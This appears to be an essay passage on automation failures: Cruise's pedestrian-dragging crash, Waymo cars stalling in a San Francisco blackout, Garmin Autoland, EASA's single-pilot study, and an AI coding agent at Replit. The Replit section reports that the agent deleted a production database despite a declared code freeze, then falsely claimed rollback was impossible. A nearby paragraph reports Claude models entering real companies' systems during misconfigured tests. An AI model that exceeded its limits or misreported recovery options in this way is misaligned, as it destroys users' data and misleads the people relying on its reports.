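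The car could have waited before choosing. Because moving may kill somebody and waiting just blocks a lane, the threshold rule implies that the software should have required near certainty before moving the car. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car's cameras within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. One of them later described seeing the woman on the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Koopman thinks a brief wait for the remote staff would have been justified. He suggests that Cruise may have favoured quick pull-overs because its cars had been heavily criticised for stopping and blocking streets.

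A camera on the car's left side showed the woman's legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them as a person's. A much cruder check ended the dragging. Her body resisted the car's movement, so one rear wheel turned by a different amount from the others. The software treated this mismatch as a malfunction and stopped the car, which might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Like the timer that would have caught Remote Agent's deadlock, this check could detect a problem without identifying its cause.

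Cruise's staff called the sequence of events an "insane hypothetical", and its chief executive called it extremely rare. Koopman argues that robotaxis are bound to meet severe and messy situations that their designers consider unforeseeable. He is right that rarity is a poor excuse here. The designers only had to allow for a person being under the car after a collision, and could have done so without predicting that a Nissan would throw a pedestrian into the next lane. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would have investigated before driving on.

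The people meant to back up the software were also slow to learn what had happened. Cruise first classed the crash as minor, based on its remote staff's description. An engineer told the company's crisis team about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash. Cruise had a written plan for such incidents, but its staff abandoned it as "too manually intensive". California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks after the crash, accusing Cruise of failing to disclose the dragging.

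Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. It said the car would have stayed where it was with the corrected version.

### Hundreds of robotaxis that needed help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo had 829 robotaxis operating in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

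Waymo had prepared for dark traffic lights. Its cars treat an intersection with dark lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. If the software is uncertain, it sends a request to a remote worker and waits for confirmation that the car may go. The company adopted this confirmation step as a precaution when it had few cars, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and it had worked in smaller outages. On the day of the power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

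For the first few hours there was little trouble. Waymo (2026) told the California regulator that requests to its remote staff rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., so the staff took longer to answer and some cars sat waiting at intersections. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Over the 11 hours, its cars made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without help. The car eventually drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo cautioned that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

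Asking for help is a sensible rule for one car, but it can fail when many cars need help at once. Suppose a company has 800 cars on the road, each with a 1% chance of requesting help in any given minute, and its staff can answer 20 requests a minute. On average, 8 requests arrive each minute. If the cars run into trouble independently, more than 20 requests will arrive in the same minute only about once a week.

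Now suppose a blackout raises each car's chance to 4%. The cars send 32 requests a minute and a queue forms. Cars that are already waiting send no new requests, so the queue stops growing once 300 cars are in it, because the other 500 then send

500 × 0.04 = 20 requests per minute,

which is as many as the staff can answer. A car joining the queue waits 300/20, or 15, minutes. This is a common-cause failure. Every car relied on the same staff as its backup, and one event used up that backup for all of them.

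According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the jam might have required moving particular cars first. That is hard to organise if the software and the remote staff deal with each car separately. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the event an "operational management failure".

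A stopped car may endanger other people even when its passengers are safe. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a stopped Waymo car had blocked its way. Firefighters heading for the substation fire had to move another stopped Waymo. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Waymo apologised at a later city hearing and said the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed its answers on the hotline, according to a summary by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA.

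The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because cars that had stopped taking passengers were still on the streets. The city acknowledged that it often could not separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

Waymo has since added a system that alerts its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark a whole area as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context, so they send fewer requests. People can now make one judgement about the blackout instead of hundreds about separate intersections. This should prevent the same queue, although a mistake in marking the area would affect every car in it.

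The changes dealt with dark signals, but the next large disruption came from heavy traffic after a fireworks display. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in that traffic, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Later that month, San Francisco's mayor asked California for standards covering driverless cars in emergencies and at major events, as ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports. In August, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) described Waymo's cars as still meeting situations they had no script for as the company expanded to 15 US cities.

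Waymo called the blackout a "novel challenge". The city replied that everyone knows large power cuts, earthquakes and other disasters will happen. It asked regulators to require each company to have an emergency plan that matches the size of its fleet, and to practise it with the city. This seems better than correcting one cause at a time, because a company with enough people and tow trucks to clear several hundred stopped cars could do so whether the cause was a blackout, a crowd or a software fault.

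### A deleted database and a false report

Replit runs an online service in which an agent writes and runs software for users. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business network SaaStr, was testing it in a 12-day experiment. He declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, and repeated the instruction several times. The agent still deleted the production database, which held the application's live data, according to AI Incident Database's *Replit*.

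Lemkin then asked about restoring an earlier version of the database, and the agent told him this was impossible because it had destroyed them all. He tried anyway, and on 18 July he posted that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work" (reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*). According to the AI Incident Database, the false answer delayed the recovery. Its entry also lists significant data loss, so it is unclear whether Lemkin got everything back.

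The agent's false answer could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. A user who believed it might have given up on recoverable data, or overwritten the backups while starting again. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options existed. A user cannot easily tell which happened, but can check the answer by trying to restore a backup into a separate copy.

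Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that when Lemkin asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking". This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model cannot observe its own computation, and panic is a plausible explanation to give an angry customer whether or not it is true.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". Over the following weekend, the company began separating the agents' development databases from those holding live data. Masad also said that users could restore a backup with one click, and that Replit was building a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing anything. NDTV reports that he offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation.

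Separating the databases is the strongest of these remedies because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. Lemkin's code freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to delete the data. These details come mainly from Lemkin's and Masad's posts, so they are less certain than the account of the Cruise crash, where outside engineers examined the car's recorded data.

Agents can also be wrong about whether their surroundings are real. In cybersecurity tests, Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs in which a model entered a real organisation's systems. The model recognised that its target was real and stopped unprompted only in the most recent incident, according to a company statement quoted in Constellation Research's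 *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, which evaluates AI models, investigate the incidents independently.

### An aircraft that landed itself

On the day of the San Francisco blackout, a twin-propeller King Air B200 carrying two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet over Colorado. People can lose consciousness within minutes at that height without extra oxygen, so the pilots put on their masks. They also lost contact with air traffic control.

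The aircraft had Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system that can fly and land an aircraft without a pilot. FLYING's *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that the pressure problem activated it automatically. Autoland chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and radioed the controllers. It then flew the approach, landed and stopped on the runway. Nobody was hurt. Garmin said this was the first time Autoland had landed an aircraft in a real emergency.

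The pilots were conscious throughout and could have switched Autoland off, but they left it on and monitored it because the flying conditions were complex. Its automated radio calls announced "pilot incapacitation", according to Particle.news' *Garmin Autoland Executes First Real-World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado*. Like the Cruise car's, this diagnosis was wrong, but it did no harm because landing at a nearby airport was also a good response to the real problem.

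Autoland gives many emergencies the same response. Whether the pilot has fainted, had a heart attack or run short of oxygen, the aircraft needs to reach a suitable runway without the pilot's help. Garmin's engineers could therefore prepare and test one response thoroughly instead of writing one for each cause. NASA's thrust-only control software used the same principle for aircraft that had lost their control surfaces.

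Landing also avoids the need to repair the original fault in the air. Thurber (2025), in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*, reports that the aircraft flew on to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet. Pilots can breathe at that altitude without cabin pressure, so the crew could continue safely whether or not anyone had repaired the pressurisation.

This approach works only if the aircraft can still fly normally, because Autoland replaces the pilot and needs working engines, controls and sensors. On United 232, it would have sent commands to control surfaces that could no longer move. An unnecessary landing also forces controllers to clear other traffic out of the way, but that is usually a small problem compared with leaving an aircraft without a pilot.

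One success is weak evidence of how often Autoland will work. Even a system that works in only one emergency out of twenty could have succeeded in its first. The testing behind Autoland's certification is better evidence. The King Air's emergency was also inside the design envelope, since Autoland was built to handle loss of pressure. Two conscious pilots could have taken over if it made a mistake.

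### Flying airliners with fewer pilots

Large airliners carry at least two pilots, and an EASA research project has studied whether automation could make one enough. It considered "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested, and "single-pilot operations", which would have only one pilot for the whole flight.

A group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre studied whether smaller crews could be at least as safe as present ones. The researchers developed a way to assess the risks and ran simulator experiments. In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) evaluated how flying alone during the cruise affected pilots' workload, situational awareness and decisions, both in normal flight and when something failed.

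The final report, published in June 2025, concluded that an equal level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", as quoted in African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. A lone pilot might fall ill or become drowsy, and would have nobody to catch their mistakes. afm.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that present cockpit technology could not reduce these risks enough.

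The finding applies to present cockpits and does not establish that smaller crews would cause more accidents. It mainly concerns flying alone during the cruise, because the project planned only a preliminary analysis of single-pilot flights.

EASA paused its work towards new rules. Before it reconsiders, EASA wants automatic safety backups and cockpits that can help manage the pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health, and detect security threats, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. A system like Autoland could be one of those backups. It would land the plane if the pilot collapsed, but it would not help a pilot who had misunderstood a failure.

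Manufacturers hope that better automation will make smaller crews safe and cheaper. EASA said it was studying the idea because of technological progress, possible gains in safety and efficiency, and the industry's needs. afm.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) reported that Airbus was expected to continue its research after the pause. There is some historical support for their case. United 232 had a flight engineer as well as two pilots, while modern airliners fly without a flight engineer, and fatal accidents have become much rarer.

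Pilots' unions argue that the proposals put money before safety. The European Cockpit Association, which represents these unions in Europe, objects to removing highly qualified safety professionals from the cockpit and says that putting economic gain or even innovation first has tended to harm flight safety. The unions have jobs to protect and manufacturers have aircraft to sell, so the evidence matters more than either side's motives.

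On Air France 447, one co-pilot told the other to descend. A lone pilot would not have received that warning, but it did not prevent the crash.

Accident records can't show how often such warnings prevent a disaster, because a mistake that a colleague catches in time usually causes no accident. Simulators can help if researchers give the same unexpected failures to a normal crew and to a single pilot with automation. Some of the failures would have to be ones the automation's designers had not seen, since a second pilot may be most useful when the automation has no response ready.
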